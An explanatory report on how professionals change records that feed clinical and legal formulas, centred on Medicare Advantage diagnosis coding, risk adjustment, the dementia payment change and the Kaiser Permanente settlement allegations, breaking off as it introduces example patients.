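# How professionals change records that feed clinical and legal algorithms

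## How a record becomes an input, and three reasons it may change

Doctors, nurses and court officers write records mainly so that other people can act on them. Many of those records also feed formulas. A formula here means any fixed rule that turns entries into a number or a category, whether it is a points table on a sheet of paper or a statistical model with hundreds of terms. Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people, uses formulas to calculate what it pays hospitals. Transplant systems use them to order waiting lists, and American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial or to find the recommended range for a prison sentence.

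The people who write the entries often know roughly how the formula will use them. Economists and social scientists have studied the effects of this for about half a century and found that records change once money or liberty depends on them. A record may change because someone wrote something false, because someone began recording things they used to leave out, or because the patients themselves are different.

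### From a blood test to a payment

A record of diabetes, for example, starts when a laboratory finds at least 126 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood after a fast, or a haemoglobin A1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) of 6.5% or more. Gwira, Fryar and Gu (2024), in *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults*, used those thresholds to find undiagnosed cases in a US national survey. The clinician already has some influence at this stage, because a patient who is not tested will not get the diagnosis.

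The clinician then writes the note. They may enter "type 2 diabetes", copy the phrase from last year's note, or leave it out because the patient came about a sprained ankle. Software may fill in part of the text.

A coder, who may never meet the patient, then translates the note into a standard diagnosis code. Under CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting*, in the edition that took effect in October 2026, the coder relies on the clinician's statement that the patient has a condition and does not test it against clinical criteria. The coder must ask the clinician only if parts of the record conflict. So if the clinician's statement is false, a coder who follows the rules will still assign the matching code. The coder may also record a causal link that the clinician never stated. Where the code index joins two conditions with the word "with", the coder records them as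 related unless the note rules the connection out or another guideline requires the clinician to make it.

The code then has to fit on a claim form, which limits how many diagnoses a hospital can list. *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* reports that in November 2010, 81% of the Medicare hospital admissions studied listed nine or ten diagnoses, the most that the electronic format allowed. Medicare urged hospitals to switch to a format with room for twenty-five, and in January 2011, 70% of admissions listed eleven or more. Patients probably had not become that much sicker in two months, but the extra codes raised their risk scores, and Medicare judges a hospital's readmissions against those scores. When Ody, Msall and colleagues set the extra codes aside, the fall in readmissions that earlier studies had credited to a new penalty shrank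 by 48%.

In the last step, the formula calculates a payment. For a hospital stay, Medicare assigns the patient to a diagnosis-related group, or DRG, and multiplies the group's weight by the hospital's base rate. *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2019) reports that this rate ranged from about $2,992 to $7,541 in 2008. Certain secondary diagnoses, which Medicare classes as complications, move the stay into a group with a higher weight. The agency that owns the formula can also change the outcome without changing any records. Medicare tightened its list of complications in late 2007. Under the old list, 77.7% of 2006 admissions had a qualifying complication, while 40.3% would have had one under the new list.

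Court records become inputs in fewer steps. A pretrial officer interviews a defendant, decides whether occasional work counts as a job, and ticks a box. Software adds up the points, and a judge sees the score. The same person may hear the answer and turn it into an input, without a separate coder.

### Misreporting, fuller recording and real change

Misreporting means recording something untrue about the person or event. The term covers honest mistakes as well as lies, since the formula gives the same result for both. Fuller recording means writing down a true fact that earlier records omitted. A real change is a change in the care, condition or conduct itself that is recorded accurately.

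Suppose a clinic has 100 patients. Ten have diabetes on record, and another five have the disease but no record of it. These proportions are close to the national rates that Gwira and colleagues found, with diagnosed diabetes in 11.3% of US adults and undiagnosed diabetes in 4.5%. An insurer then begins to pay the clinic more for each patient with recorded diabetes, and a year later the clinic has fifteen.

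| Explanation | The five newly recorded patients | Patients who truly have diabetes, before and after | Errors in the record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | do not have diabetes | 15 and 15 | five false entries and five missing ones |
| Fuller recording | had it all along | 15 and 15 | none |
| Real change | developed it during the year | 15 and 20 | five missing entries |

The insurer sees fifteen recorded diabetics in every case and pays the same amount. Under misreporting, a third of the names are wrong, but the count equals the true number of diabetics, so an auditor who compared the clinic's rate with the national survey would find nothing odd.

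To tell the explanations apart, an auditor needs an independent measure, which is evidence of the same fact from a source that the record's author does not control. For example, a laboratory could test the five patients' blood sugar. Results below the thresholds would suggest misreporting. However, a normal result proves little in a patient who takes medication, because treatment can lower a diabetic patient's blood sugar. High results would rule out misreporting, but the auditor would still need a blood result from before the payment rule began to distinguish fuller recording from real change.

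Some cases fit more than one definition. If the new payment prompts the clinic to test everybody, and the tests find the five undiagnosed patients, the record of the disease becomes more complete and the testing is also a real change in care. Health economists call this case finding, and payers sometimes want it. *Socioeconomic inequalities in disease prevalence by age and sex*, a study of English family practices, describes a national payment scheme that rewards practices for finding cases but discourages over-reporting by also tying payment to treating the patients they find.

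Fuller recording can still make a formula inaccurate, even when every entry is honest. If the insurer set its price per diabetic when clinics recorded only ten in every hundred patients, and they now record fifteen, it pays for all fifteen at a price based on the earlier undercount, though the patients are no sicker than before.

In real data, records usually change for a mixture of these reasons. In the 1980s the average DRG weight of Medicare's hospital patients kept rising, and critics suspected "DRG creep", a drift toward better-paid codes. Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990), in *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index Is DRG Creep?*, recoded a nationally representative sample of 7,887 charts. About two-thirds of the rise between 1986 and 1987 came from patients with genuinely more complex cases. Most of the rest came from more complete coding, and some from changes to the software that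 sorts stays into groups. For the following year, Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1991), in *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?*, traced only half of the rise to real change. The whole rise that year cost Medicare $1.5 billion.

Researchers who cannot recode thousands of charts look for a situation in which the explanations predict different results. Gowrisankaran and colleagues compared "bill inflation", meaning codes that a thorough audit would reverse, with "costly coding", in which hospitals omit true complications because documenting them takes work. The 2007 reform demanded more specific documentation, which electronic records make easier. Hospitals that already had such records then raised their share of stays in the better-paid groups by 1.64 percentage points relative to other hospitals. Either explanation fits that result. But in 2008 Medicare began to cut payments for certain complications that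 patients acquire in hospital, such as infections from urinary catheters, and the hospitals with electronic records reported more of those too. Bill inflation does not explain this, because reporting them lost the hospitals money. The argument is convincing for the penalised complications but weaker for all other codes, since the researchers worked from claims and did not check charts.

The dispute continues. Crespin et al. (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, studied five states from 2011 to 2019 and adjusted for changes in the mix of patients. They attributed much of the growth to upcoding, which means recording a code that pays more than the facts support. The hospital federation FAH has responded to research of this kind by describing the change as "correct coding". It says healthier patients now get treatment without admission,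 so those who are admitted are sicker on average. The Moran Company, a consultancy whose critique the American Hospital Association published, objected that Medicare's method for measuring coding changes cannot separate the possible causes of a rise in average severity. Hospitals have an interest in that conclusion, but the objection is fair because any real severity that an adjustment misses is counted as upcoding.

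### Why people change an entry

Researchers have studied revenue more than any other motive, and it can lower counts as well as raise them. In 2004 the UK's National Health Service began paying family practices partly by the share of eligible patients who met treatment targets. A practice could declare some patients unsuitable for a target, for example because they were terminally ill, which removed them from the denominator. For one diabetes target, a practice earned the full payment once half of its eligible patients had their blood sugar under control. A practice with 100 diabetic patients, 45 of whom met the target, would score 45%. If its doctors declared ten of the others unsuitable, the score would rise to 45 out of 90, or 50%, and the practice would collect the full payment without treating anyone differently.

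*Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) looked for this in 916 Scottish practices. Practices that had missed a target's upper threshold in the first year excluded more patients in the second, and the paper estimates that about 11% of exclusions may have been improper. Practices that had already passed the threshold could instead earn more by having more patients on the disease register, and they recorded about 3.5% more disease than they otherwise would have. These are inferences from practice-level totals. A well-run practice might both hit its targets and find more cases, and the study's controls for patients and practices only partly rule this out. The study also found that doctors did a good deal of work that the scheme did not pay for. Practices above the thresholds could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing income.

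Other people change entries to help someone. A doctor may describe an illness as worse than it is so that an insurer will approve a treatment, and a court officer may give a defendant the benefit of the doubt about a job or an address. They gain nothing themselves and may see the change as part of their duty of care.

Fear of blame can change the care patients receive even when the record stays accurate. New York publishes death rates for doctors who perform angioplasty, a procedure that opens narrowed heart arteries. Robeznieks (2005), in *Publication of mortality data affects angioplasty rates*, reported on a survey in which almost 80% of the responding cardiologists agreed that publication had influenced their decisions about high-risk patients. A doctor who turns such a patient away improves the published figure without falsifying any record. However, the survey relied on doctors' own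 accounts and did not measure how many patients went without the procedure.

Professionals who are trying to save time mostly leave things out, but a busy clinician can also create false entries by copying an old note or accepting a suggestion from software. Hospital data from Gowrisankaran and colleagues fit the idea that effort affects what gets recorded. After the 2007 reform, hospitals with electronic records reported relatively more complications for patients who did not have surgery and relatively fewer for those who did. The researchers attribute this difference to surgeons spending less time with the record system.

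Finally, a professional may think the tool is wrong about a particular person. Many systems let the professional record an override, which departs from the tool's recommendation but leaves its inputs unchanged. The professional can instead adjust an input until the formula gives the answer they want. An adjusted input looks like any other entry, so supervisors and researchers can't count these adjustments the way they can count overrides.

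Knowing the motive for a change is not enough to tell which kind of change took place. Financial incentives, for example, can encourage honest recording. *Improving the Recording of Diagnoses in Primary Care with Team Incentives* describes how health administrators in the Finnish city of Espoo, concerned that missing diagnoses hamper planning, used such incentives to get care teams to record them.

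### Goodhart's and Campbell's observations

Most discussions of this problem draw on two remarks from the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had watched British officials try to steer the economy through the money supply. He examined that experience in a paper he later reprinted (Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*). The statistical relationships the officials relied on broke down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the quantities they had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his later account, *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he calls it a throwaway line.

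An explainer from Lancaster University illustrates the point with wedding rings. Ring sales may go along with marriages, and marriages with births, but restricting ring sales would not reduce births. Similarly, a recorded diabetes diagnosis may predict a patient's future costs fairly well while nobody is paid for recording it, but it becomes a weaker predictor once clinics earn money from it and add milder or false cases.

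Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued more broadly that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that a police force solves. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints, or by waiting to record them until they had solved the case, and this was hard to check because no independent record of the complaints existed. The pressure also affected sentencing, because burglars could earn lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. Campbell noted that the census and the cost-of-living index seemed relatively resistant to corruption, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

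Neither man gave a rate at which accuracy declines, and neither observation is enough to identify the cause in a particular case. Most of the rise that Carter and colleagues examined in their chart study was real, so not every rise should be treated as corruption.

### What to ask about a changed record

Some questions are therefore worth asking about each case. Who wrote the entry, and who could alter it afterwards? What was it used to decide, such as a payment, a place in a queue or whether to detain someone? What changed? What evidence showed the change, and what else could explain it?

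Good evidence on one of these points may leave another open. British doctors can mark atrial fibrillation, a disorder of heart rhythm, as "resolved". *An interrupted time-series analysis of the effects of withdrawal of financial incentives* used the records of about 14 million patients. The rate of these entries was low and stable until April 2006, when the national payment scheme began to cover the condition, and then it rose markedly. When Scotland withdrew the incentive ten years later, the researchers saw no clear fall, but their estimates were too imprecise to exclude one. The timing of the rise is strong evidence that the payment scheme affected the entries. It does not establish whether doctors were marking the disorder as resolved in patients who still had it, or correcting old registers that nobody had a reason to correct before.

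## Diagnosis codes and payment in Medicare Advantage

Americans who qualify for Medicare can choose between two forms of coverage. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, mostly for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a monthly amount for each member, and the insurer covers the member's care. By 2025, 55% of eligible people had chosen Medicare Advantage, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress on Medicare.

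If Medicare paid insurers the same amount for every member, they would profit from healthy people and have a reason to avoid sick ones. Medicare therefore pays more for members whose records show more illness, a method known as risk adjustment. Under this method, many diagnoses increase an insurer's payment. A doctor in traditional Medicare usually earns nothing extra for recording the same diagnosis, because most pay there depends on procedures.

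### How the risk score works

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, gives each member a risk score. The score starts with an amount for the person's age and sex, which also depends on whether they receive Medicaid (the programme for people with low incomes) or live in an institution. CMS then adds an amount for each payment category in the person's record. A payment category, formally a hierarchical condition category (HCC), is a group of related diagnoses. If several categories cover different severities of one disease, only the most severe counts.

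CMS estimates these amounts from what patients with the same characteristics cost in traditional Medicare. It divides them by the average cost per patient, so that a score of 1.0 means average expected cost. Apart from a rescaling that CMS updates each year, the calculation is:

risk score = demographic amount + amounts for all recorded payment categories

payment = base rate × risk score × (1 − 0.059)

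The last term is a 5.9% cut that CMS makes to every Medicare Advantage score because insurers record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. The base rate depends on the county and the insurer's bid.

MedPAC's example is an 80-year-old man who does not receive Medicaid. It uses 2022 dollar values and leaves out the 5.9% cut.

| In the man's record | Adds per year | Annual payment |
|---|---|---|
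| Age and sex only | $6,726 | $6,726 |
| Diabetes without complications | $1,284 | $8,010 |
| Vascular disease | $3,620 | $11,630 |

The vascular disease code raises the payment by 45%. With the cut, it would still add about $3,400. CMS has since replaced the 2022 version of the model and changed many of the amounts, but the model still adds them up the same way. An extra category from among the twenty most common raises the payment by an average of about $3,400 a year. Diagnoses from one year set the payment for the next, so even a lifelong condition must be recorded again every year for the insurer to keep being paid for it.

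### Why true diagnoses can still lead to overpayment

The amounts come from traditional Medicare, where doctors leave many diagnoses out. Suppose the clinic from the earlier example, where fifteen of 100 patients have diabetes and ten have it on record, has only traditional Medicare patients. A patient with diabetes costs $12,000 a year and any other patient costs $8,000. The statisticians who fit the model see only the codes. The ten recorded patients cost $12,000 each, while the other ninety cost $8,222 on average because five of them have unrecorded diabetes. The model therefore starts everyone at $8,222 and adds $3,778 for a diabetes code.

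An insurer then enrols an identical group of 100 people and records all fifteen cases of diabetes. Medicare pays $8,222 for each of the 100 people and another $3,778 for each of the fifteen with diabetes, about $878,900 in total. The same people would have cost $860,000 in traditional Medicare. The insurer receives nearly $19,000 too much because the starting amount already includes some of the cost of unrecorded diabetes, and Medicare pays that cost again when the insurer records the cases.

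False diagnoses also raise payments, but a finding that Medicare overpays does not show that anyone lied. Many of the estimates below measure only the overpayment.

### Chart reviews and health risk assessments

Medicare Advantage insurers can add diagnoses in ways that are rare in traditional Medicare. In a chart review, staff or contractors read a member's medical records after the visit and look for diagnoses that were never submitted to CMS. Some are missing for innocent reasons, such as a doctor leaving a condition off the claim or a visit producing more diagnoses than the form had room for, a limit that also distorted Medicare's readmission figures. But according to MedPAC, some insurers appear to choose charts that are likely to raise revenue, and use artificial intelligence to find them. Several lawsuits allege that insurers searched charts for new diagnoses without checking the ones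 they had already submitted.

A health risk assessment is a structured review of a patient's health. Anyone in Medicare can have one at an annual wellness visit, and Medicare Advantage insurers often arrange one in the member's home. Because the assessment may rely on what patients report, it can include diseases they no longer have or never had.

MedPAC searched the 2022 records for payment categories that came only from one of these sources, with no other record that a doctor or hospital had treated the condition that year.

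| | Chart reviews | Health risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Payment categories identified | 33.2 million | 17.1 million |
| Categories with no other source | 9.0 million | 5.7 million |
| Members with at least one such category | 5.8 million | 3.5 million |
| Resulting payments in 2023 | $24 billion | $15 billion |

Together they accounted for about $34 billion, or 8% of all payments to insurers. That is less than the sum of the two figures, presumably because some diagnoses count in both. Home visits produced about a fifth of the money from health risk assessments, and annual wellness and introductory visits produced the rest.

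A diagnosis with no other source could be false, since someone with serious heart failure would normally see a doctor about it at least once a year. But a true diagnosis can also go untreated for a year, as with an amputation or a mild condition that may need no attention. MedPAC mainly objects to the payment, arguing that Medicare should not pay extra for a condition nobody managed. That position is reasonable, but the $34 billion is not an estimate of false diagnoses.

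Insurers can also influence which diagnoses doctors record. Some send doctors a form listing diagnoses a patient probably has, based on old claims or prescriptions, and pay them for completing it or for each code submitted. Others pay medical groups a share of the insurer's revenue, so a higher risk score raises the group's income too.

MedPAC describes a 2025 working paper by Meyers and colleagues that tracked patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices, many of which work under such arrangements. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five, but they did not use more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. Prescriptions are a useful check because patients who become much sicker often need more medicines. A real decline in health is therefore unlikely, but the higher scores could reflect either false codes or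 true conditions that needed no new treatment.

### What happens when a county's patients switch

To estimate how much more insurers record, Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, looked at whole local markets as Medicare Advantage enrolment changed. Comparing the two programmes' average risk scores would not reveal this difference, because healthier or sicker people may prefer one programme to the other.

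Suppose a county's residents would have an average risk score of 1.00 if doctors recorded everyone's diagnoses as they do in traditional Medicare, and that insurers' records raise a person's score by 10%. If a fifth of residents are in Medicare Advantage and their health is average, the county's average score is 1.02. If two-fifths are, it is 1.04. Healthier people may be more likely to switch, but switching does not itself make the county's residents sicker. So if the average score across both programmes rises as more people join Medicare Advantage, the likely cause is a difference in recording.

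Geruso and Layton found that Medicare Advantage members' risk scores were 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The gap was wider where insurers had closer ties to provider organisations. The estimate depends on a county's real health not changing in step with enrolment. It also measures the total effect of extra recording, so it does not show how many of the added diagnoses were true.

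The word "upcoding" can mislead because it has several meanings, as Dowd (2025) notes in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*. Some people use it to mean fraud. A definition from the research organisation RAND covers coding any patient as more complex than they would be coded if complexity did not affect payment. That would include a true diagnosis that a doctor recorded only because it paid. MedPAC prefers the term "coding intensity", which applies whether or not the codes are right.

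### MedPAC's estimate

MedPAC uses a method that Kronick and Chua developed in 2021. It divides the ratio of average risk scores in the two programmes by the ratio expected from members' age, sex, Medicaid status and residence in an institution. MedPAC treats the result as coding intensity. These figures are for 2024 and cover people who had been in Medicare long enough to have diagnosis-based scores. They exclude patients with kidney failure, for whom CMS uses separate models.

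| | Medicare Advantage | Traditional Medicare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk score with diagnoses | 1.186 | 1.028 | 1.153 |
| Average score from demographics alone | 1.004 | 1.005 | 0.999 |

Recorded risk in Medicare Advantage was 1.153, which is 15.4% higher than the 0.999 that demographics would predict. Including new members, who do not yet have scores based on diagnoses, lowers the figure to 14.7%. CMS then cuts scores by 5.9%, which leaves them 7.9% too high.

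For 2026, MedPAC projects a gap of about 10% before the cut and 4% after it, and the remaining 4% is worth $22 billion. That $22 billion is part of a better-known figure. MedPAC estimates that Medicare will pay insurers $76 billion, or 14%, more in 2026 than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare. Most of that, $57 billion, comes from what economists call favourable selection, meaning that the people who join tend to cost less than others with the same risk score. Without selection and coding, insurers would cost Medicare about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare. The $76 billion therefore doesn't measure inflated diagnoses, and MedPAC says it doesn't measure insurers' profits either.

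Much of the extra money goes into benefits such as dental care, which attract members. MedPAC illustrates this with two hypothetical insurers that cover the same people at the same cost of $900 a month. The first records enough diagnoses for an average risk score of 0.97 and gets $15 per member each month from Medicare for extra benefits. The second records more, which raises its score to 1.03 and its payment for extra benefits to $52. An insurer that records less than its rivals has less to spend on extra benefits, so even one that doesn't want to exaggerate has a reason to look for more codes. The total excess payments raise premiums by about $175 a year for everyone in Medicare, including people in traditional Medicare, who get none of the extra benefits.

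### The dispute over the estimate

MedPAC's method assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid status and residence are equally sick, on average, in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare. If Medicare Advantage members were sicker, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to coding. MedPAC tested the assumption by adding race and the reason a person first qualified for Medicare to the demographic model, and the estimates changed by less than one percentage point.

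Laboratory results and record reviews provide a more direct test of whether Medicare Advantage members are sicker than people in traditional Medicare. Oseran and colleagues used both in a 2025 study cited by MedPAC. They found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage, although diabetes was. Yet Kronick and colleagues found obesity 96% more often, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often, in the diagnoses that Medicare Advantage insurers submit for payment than in traditional Medicare. This is good evidence that members are not simply sicker, at least for those two conditions. Insurers may be misreporting diagnoses, or doctors in traditional Medicare may be failing to record obvious obesity. Finding out which would require checking the codes against individual patients' records.

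Other researchers have reached slightly higher totals using different methods. Jacobs and Layton followed people as they moved from traditional Medicare to an insurer, and estimated coding intensity at 18.6% for 2021. MedPAC also compares its totals with insurers' bids. If selection and coding had no effect, the bids would imply that insurers spend 28% less on medical care than traditional Medicare would. Recent studies estimate savings of 12% to 16%, which is much closer to the 18% implied by MedPAC's estimates.

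Insurers object that such comparisons undervalue what they provide. Their trade association, AHIP, commissioned the consultancy Wakely to value the annual limit on members' out-of-pocket costs, which traditional Medicare does not have. Wakely estimated 2.8%. MedPAC replied that, based on insurers' own bids, the cost was about 1% of payments, and that Wakely had left out several factors that lower it. This dispute concerns the $76 billion total and has little bearing on the diagnoses.

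A better reason for caution is that the estimate has changed a lot. In March 2025 MedPAC projected coding intensity of 16% for that year. A year later it lowered the figure to 12%, because actual risk scores under CMS's new payment model were lower than MedPAC had expected and growth in coding had slowed. The 2026 figure is also a projection, and MedPAC has only one year of scores from the new model to base it on.

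Insurers also differ widely around this average. MedPAC does not name them, but in 2024 the ten largest ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. Eight of the ten recorded enough extra diagnoses to more than offset CMS's cut. About half of all the organisations studied, with 16% of the members, recorded too few to offset the cut and lost money from it. Incomplete records in traditional Medicare seem unlikely to explain this range by themselves, because every insurer is compared with the same records. Differences in effort or honesty would explain it better, but the totals do not show which.

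In January 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, published a report on UnitedHealth Group that drew on more than 50,000 pages of the company's documents. He said the company "appears to be gaming the system". According to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*, the report discussed conditions repeatedly linked to overbilling, such as opioid dependence coded in patients who were taking painkillers as directed. UnitedHealth disputed the findings and has long denied that its coding leads to improper payments. Internal documents can show what a company was trying to do, which claims data cannot, but establishing whether a particular patient was dependent on opioids requires that patient's medical record. The Senate report also alleged that insurers had diagnosed dementia improperly, and it cited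 an 11.5% rise in new diagnoses after CMS began to pay for them again, though the research behind that figure supports a less certain conclusion.

### Dementia and the return of payment

CMS stopped paying extra for dementia in 2014, partly because it worried about upcoding. In 2018 it announced that the extra payments would return. They resumed in 2020 but depended on diagnoses from the year before, so insurers had a reason to look for dementia from 2019 onwards.

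Dementia codes were already inaccurate before the formula paid for them. *Evaluating The Accuracy Of Medicare Risk Adjustment For Alzheimer's Disease* (Festa, Price, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) compared codes from 2016 to 2018 with clinicians' reviews of patients' records. The patients belonged to an accountable care organisation, a group of providers that can share in any savings it makes for Medicare. About 7.5% had dementia. Of the patients with a dementia code, 34% did not have confirmed disease, and 22.7% of the patients with dementia had no code. Among 1,000 such patients, about 88 would have a code, including 30 without confirmed dementia, and 17 people with dementia would have none. These missed cases left room for fuller recording.

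Dementia had been diagnosed less often in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. *Role of PCPs in diagnosing dementia in traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage* (Haye, Jacobson and Zissimopoulos, 2025) compared similar patients of the same primary care doctors in 2017. New dementia diagnoses were 0.11 percentage points less common among those in Medicare Advantage.

*Trends in Incident Dementia Diagnosis Before and After Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Zissimopoulos, Joyce and Jacobson, 2023) tracked first-time dementia diagnoses among people aged 66 or over in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare from 2016 to 2020, adjusting for changes in age, sex, race and ethnicity. In Medicare Advantage, the rate fell from 3.5% in 2016 to 3.4% in 2018, then rose to 3.7% in 2019, the first year in which a dementia diagnosis counted towards insurers' payments. Members received over 74,000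 more new diagnoses in 2019 than in 2018, compared with an increase of 32,000 the year before. In traditional Medicare, the rate fell every year, from 4.3% in 2016 to 3.9% in 2019. Both programmes were at 3.6% in 2020, though the pandemic kept many people away from doctors that year.

The Senate report's figure of 11.5% comes from a later analysis. *Changes to Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment and Dementia Diagnosis in Older Adults* (Haye, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) measured the change in the rate of new dementia diagnoses in Medicare Advantage after the new rule and subtracted the change in traditional Medicare, a method called difference-in-differences. It used data from 2017 to 2020 on people living outside institutions and allowed for existing trends, which matters because the two programmes' rates were already converging before 2019. New diagnoses rose by 0.282 percentage points,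 or 11.5%, relative to traditional Medicare. The results were similar without the 2020 data, and with people who switched between the programmes included.

Dementia itself is very unlikely to have become more common among insurers' members in the year the diagnosis started to raise payments to insurers. Either doctors tested more people and recorded more of what they found, or they applied the label to people who did not have the disease. The best clue is that the increase was concentrated among Black and Hispanic patients, people aged 85 or over, and people with low incomes, groups in which dementia often goes undiagnosed. Fuller recording would produce that pattern. Haye said in *Is Medicare Advantage Really an Advantage?*, a summary by the population research organisation PRB, that the findings suggest the policy improved detection "at least in part".

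The pattern does not prove that the new diagnoses were correct, because a doubtful dementia code would also be easiest to defend for a forgetful 85-year-old. The researchers did not examine the new patients or read their charts, and they acknowledged that overdiagnosis could explain some of the rise. Researchers could test this by following the patients diagnosed in 2019. Most dementias get worse, so a large group with no decline after several years would suggest that many of the codes were wrong. Without that follow-up, the study is strong evidence that payment changed the records, but only moderate evidence that the change made them more accurate.

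### Changing what the formula pays for

CMS can reduce the payments without deciding which diagnoses are true, most simply through the flat cut to every score. The law requires a cut of at least 5.9%. CMS may cut more but never has, and it left the figure unchanged for 2027. MedPAC calculates that a full correction for 2026 would need a cut of 9.3%. It does not recommend simply raising the cut, because that would take more money from insurers that record few diagnoses and still leave an advantage to those that record the most. In 2016 it recommended first dealing with the sources of extra codes, for example by not counting diagnoses recorded in health risk assessments, and then adjusting only for the difference that remained.

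V28, a newer version of the payment model, does more to target the insurers that code most heavily. CMS phased it in from 2024 and used it for the whole risk score by 2026. It dropped or limited the value of diagnoses that insurers recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. One was angina, a type of chest pain, which the most heavily coded fifth of insurers' contracts had reported two and a half times as often as traditional Medicare.

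Diabetes shows how V28 deals with severity. Insurers had reported diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare, and diabetes with complications far more often. Some of the complicated cases may have been false, but careful coders could produce the same pattern, since the guidelines let them presume some links to diabetes that the doctor never stated. Without trying to work out which had happened, CMS gave all the diabetes categories the same value, so recording a complication no longer moves a patient into a better-paid diabetes category.

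MedPAC estimates that coding intensity in 2024 would have been about 18% under the old model and 9% under V28. The reduction was generally larger for insurers with higher coding: 23 points for those more than 25% above traditional Medicare, and 5 to 9 points for most of the groups between traditional Medicare's level and 20% above it. V28 therefore removed much of the reward for extra codes, but those codes weren't necessarily false, because insurers now also receive nothing for angina in patients who really have it. Insurers may also learn which diagnoses still raise their payments and look harder for those.

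Under CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), a diagnosis will also no longer raise a risk score if it comes from an "unlinked" chart review, meaning one that the insurer has not tied to a particular visit. The rule exempts people who switch Medicare Advantage insurers, presumably because the new insurer has no visits of its own to tie their earlier diagnoses to. CMS expects the change to lower payments by 1.53% on average, compared with 1.78% without the exemption.

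A diagnosis that isn't linked to a visit is harder to check but could still be true, so the rule will remove some accurate diagnoses along with the false ones. Insurers can still be paid for diagnoses from health risk assessments and for chart review diagnoses that they link to a visit. CMS expects the underlying trend in coding to raise risk scores by 2.5% in 2027, which is more than the new rule will lower them.

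CMS had proposed a larger change. V28 still uses diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019, and the agency wanted to refit the model on data from 2023 and 2024 so that its prices would better reflect how doctors in traditional Medicare record illness now. It decided to keep V28 for another year to give insurers more time to adjust. Payments will rise by 2.48% in 2027, or over $13 billion, not counting growth in risk scores. These changes don't involve checking individual diagnoses against patients' charts, which federal auditors do.

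## The Kaiser settlement and what chart audits can check

Checking a diagnosis code against the patient's chart works if the doctor wrote the chart without thinking about payment. In a lawsuit that Kaiser Permanente settled in January 2026, the US government alleged that Kaiser had pressed its doctors to add hundreds of thousands of diagnoses to their notes after patient visits so the notes would support the codes.

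Kaiser combines health insurers, hospitals and medical groups that work only for its own insurers. Medicare pays the insurers, which pay the medical groups. They all share one electronic record system, so staff looking for an additional diagnosis could search a patient's notes and message the doctor who wrote them.

The settlement covers claims by two former employees who sued in 2013 and 2014: Ronda Osinek, who trained Kaiser's doctors in coding, and James Taylor, a physician who helped run its coding in Colorado. The government took up the case in 2021. The fullest account is the Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022), which draws on Kaiser's emails, training slides and staff testimony. It presents the government's side, and no court has decided whether its allegations are true.

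### When a doctor may add a diagnosis

Medicare pays based on a diagnosis from an outpatient visit only if a doctor saw the patient in person and documented the condition. Under the coding guidelines, the condition must also have existed at the time of the visit and required or affected the patient's care there. Even a lifelong disease does not count if the doctor did not address it at that visit.

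Doctors may correct their notes with an addendum, which is text added after the visit it describes. CMS accepts addenda that relate to care given at the visit, as long as they show the date and author and leave the original text intact. A doctor who adjusted a patient's insulin but forgot to list diabetes can add the diagnosis later.

An added diagnosis can therefore break the rules if the patient doesn't have the disease, or if the patient has it but the visit had nothing to do with it. In the second case, the addendum may describe the patient's health accurately but still misreport the visit, if it implies that the doctor considered the disease that day. The department called both kinds of code false.

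### The alleged process

According to the department, Kaiser's staff began by searching for diagnoses that would raise payments and that nobody had reported that year. A programme called "refresh" listed old diagnoses that doctors had not yet repeated. Data-mining software looked for new diagnoses in test results, prescriptions and notes. In Colorado, Kaiser also paid doctors to read charts for conditions that no physician had ever diagnosed. Kaiser treated some people in traditional Medicare too, but allegedly did not run the data-mining software on their records, where finding more diagnoses would have earned it nothing.

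Staff then sent the doctor a query, a message about what the note should contain. Kaiser had adopted professional standards under which a query should not steer the doctor toward a diagnosis or mention money. The department cited many queries that appear to break these standards. One auditor told a doctor that an X-ray showed hardening of the aorta and asked her to "create an addendum to ADD the diagnosis".

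Software made the addendum quick to write. A doctor could type a short command to insert a sentence stating that the doctor recalled the visit and that the patient had the diagnosis. Doctors added over 150,000 diagnoses more than 90 days after the visit, including over 6,000 more than a year after it. Kaiser then submitted the codes to Medicare.

The department counted nearly 500,000 diagnoses that more than 12,500 doctors added this way from 2009 to 2018, and about $1 billion in resulting payments. The $1 billion covers every addendum Kaiser was paid for, including any legitimate ones. The department put the inflated part at hundreds of millions of dollars.

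Four of the patients in the complaint show how different the added diagnoses were.

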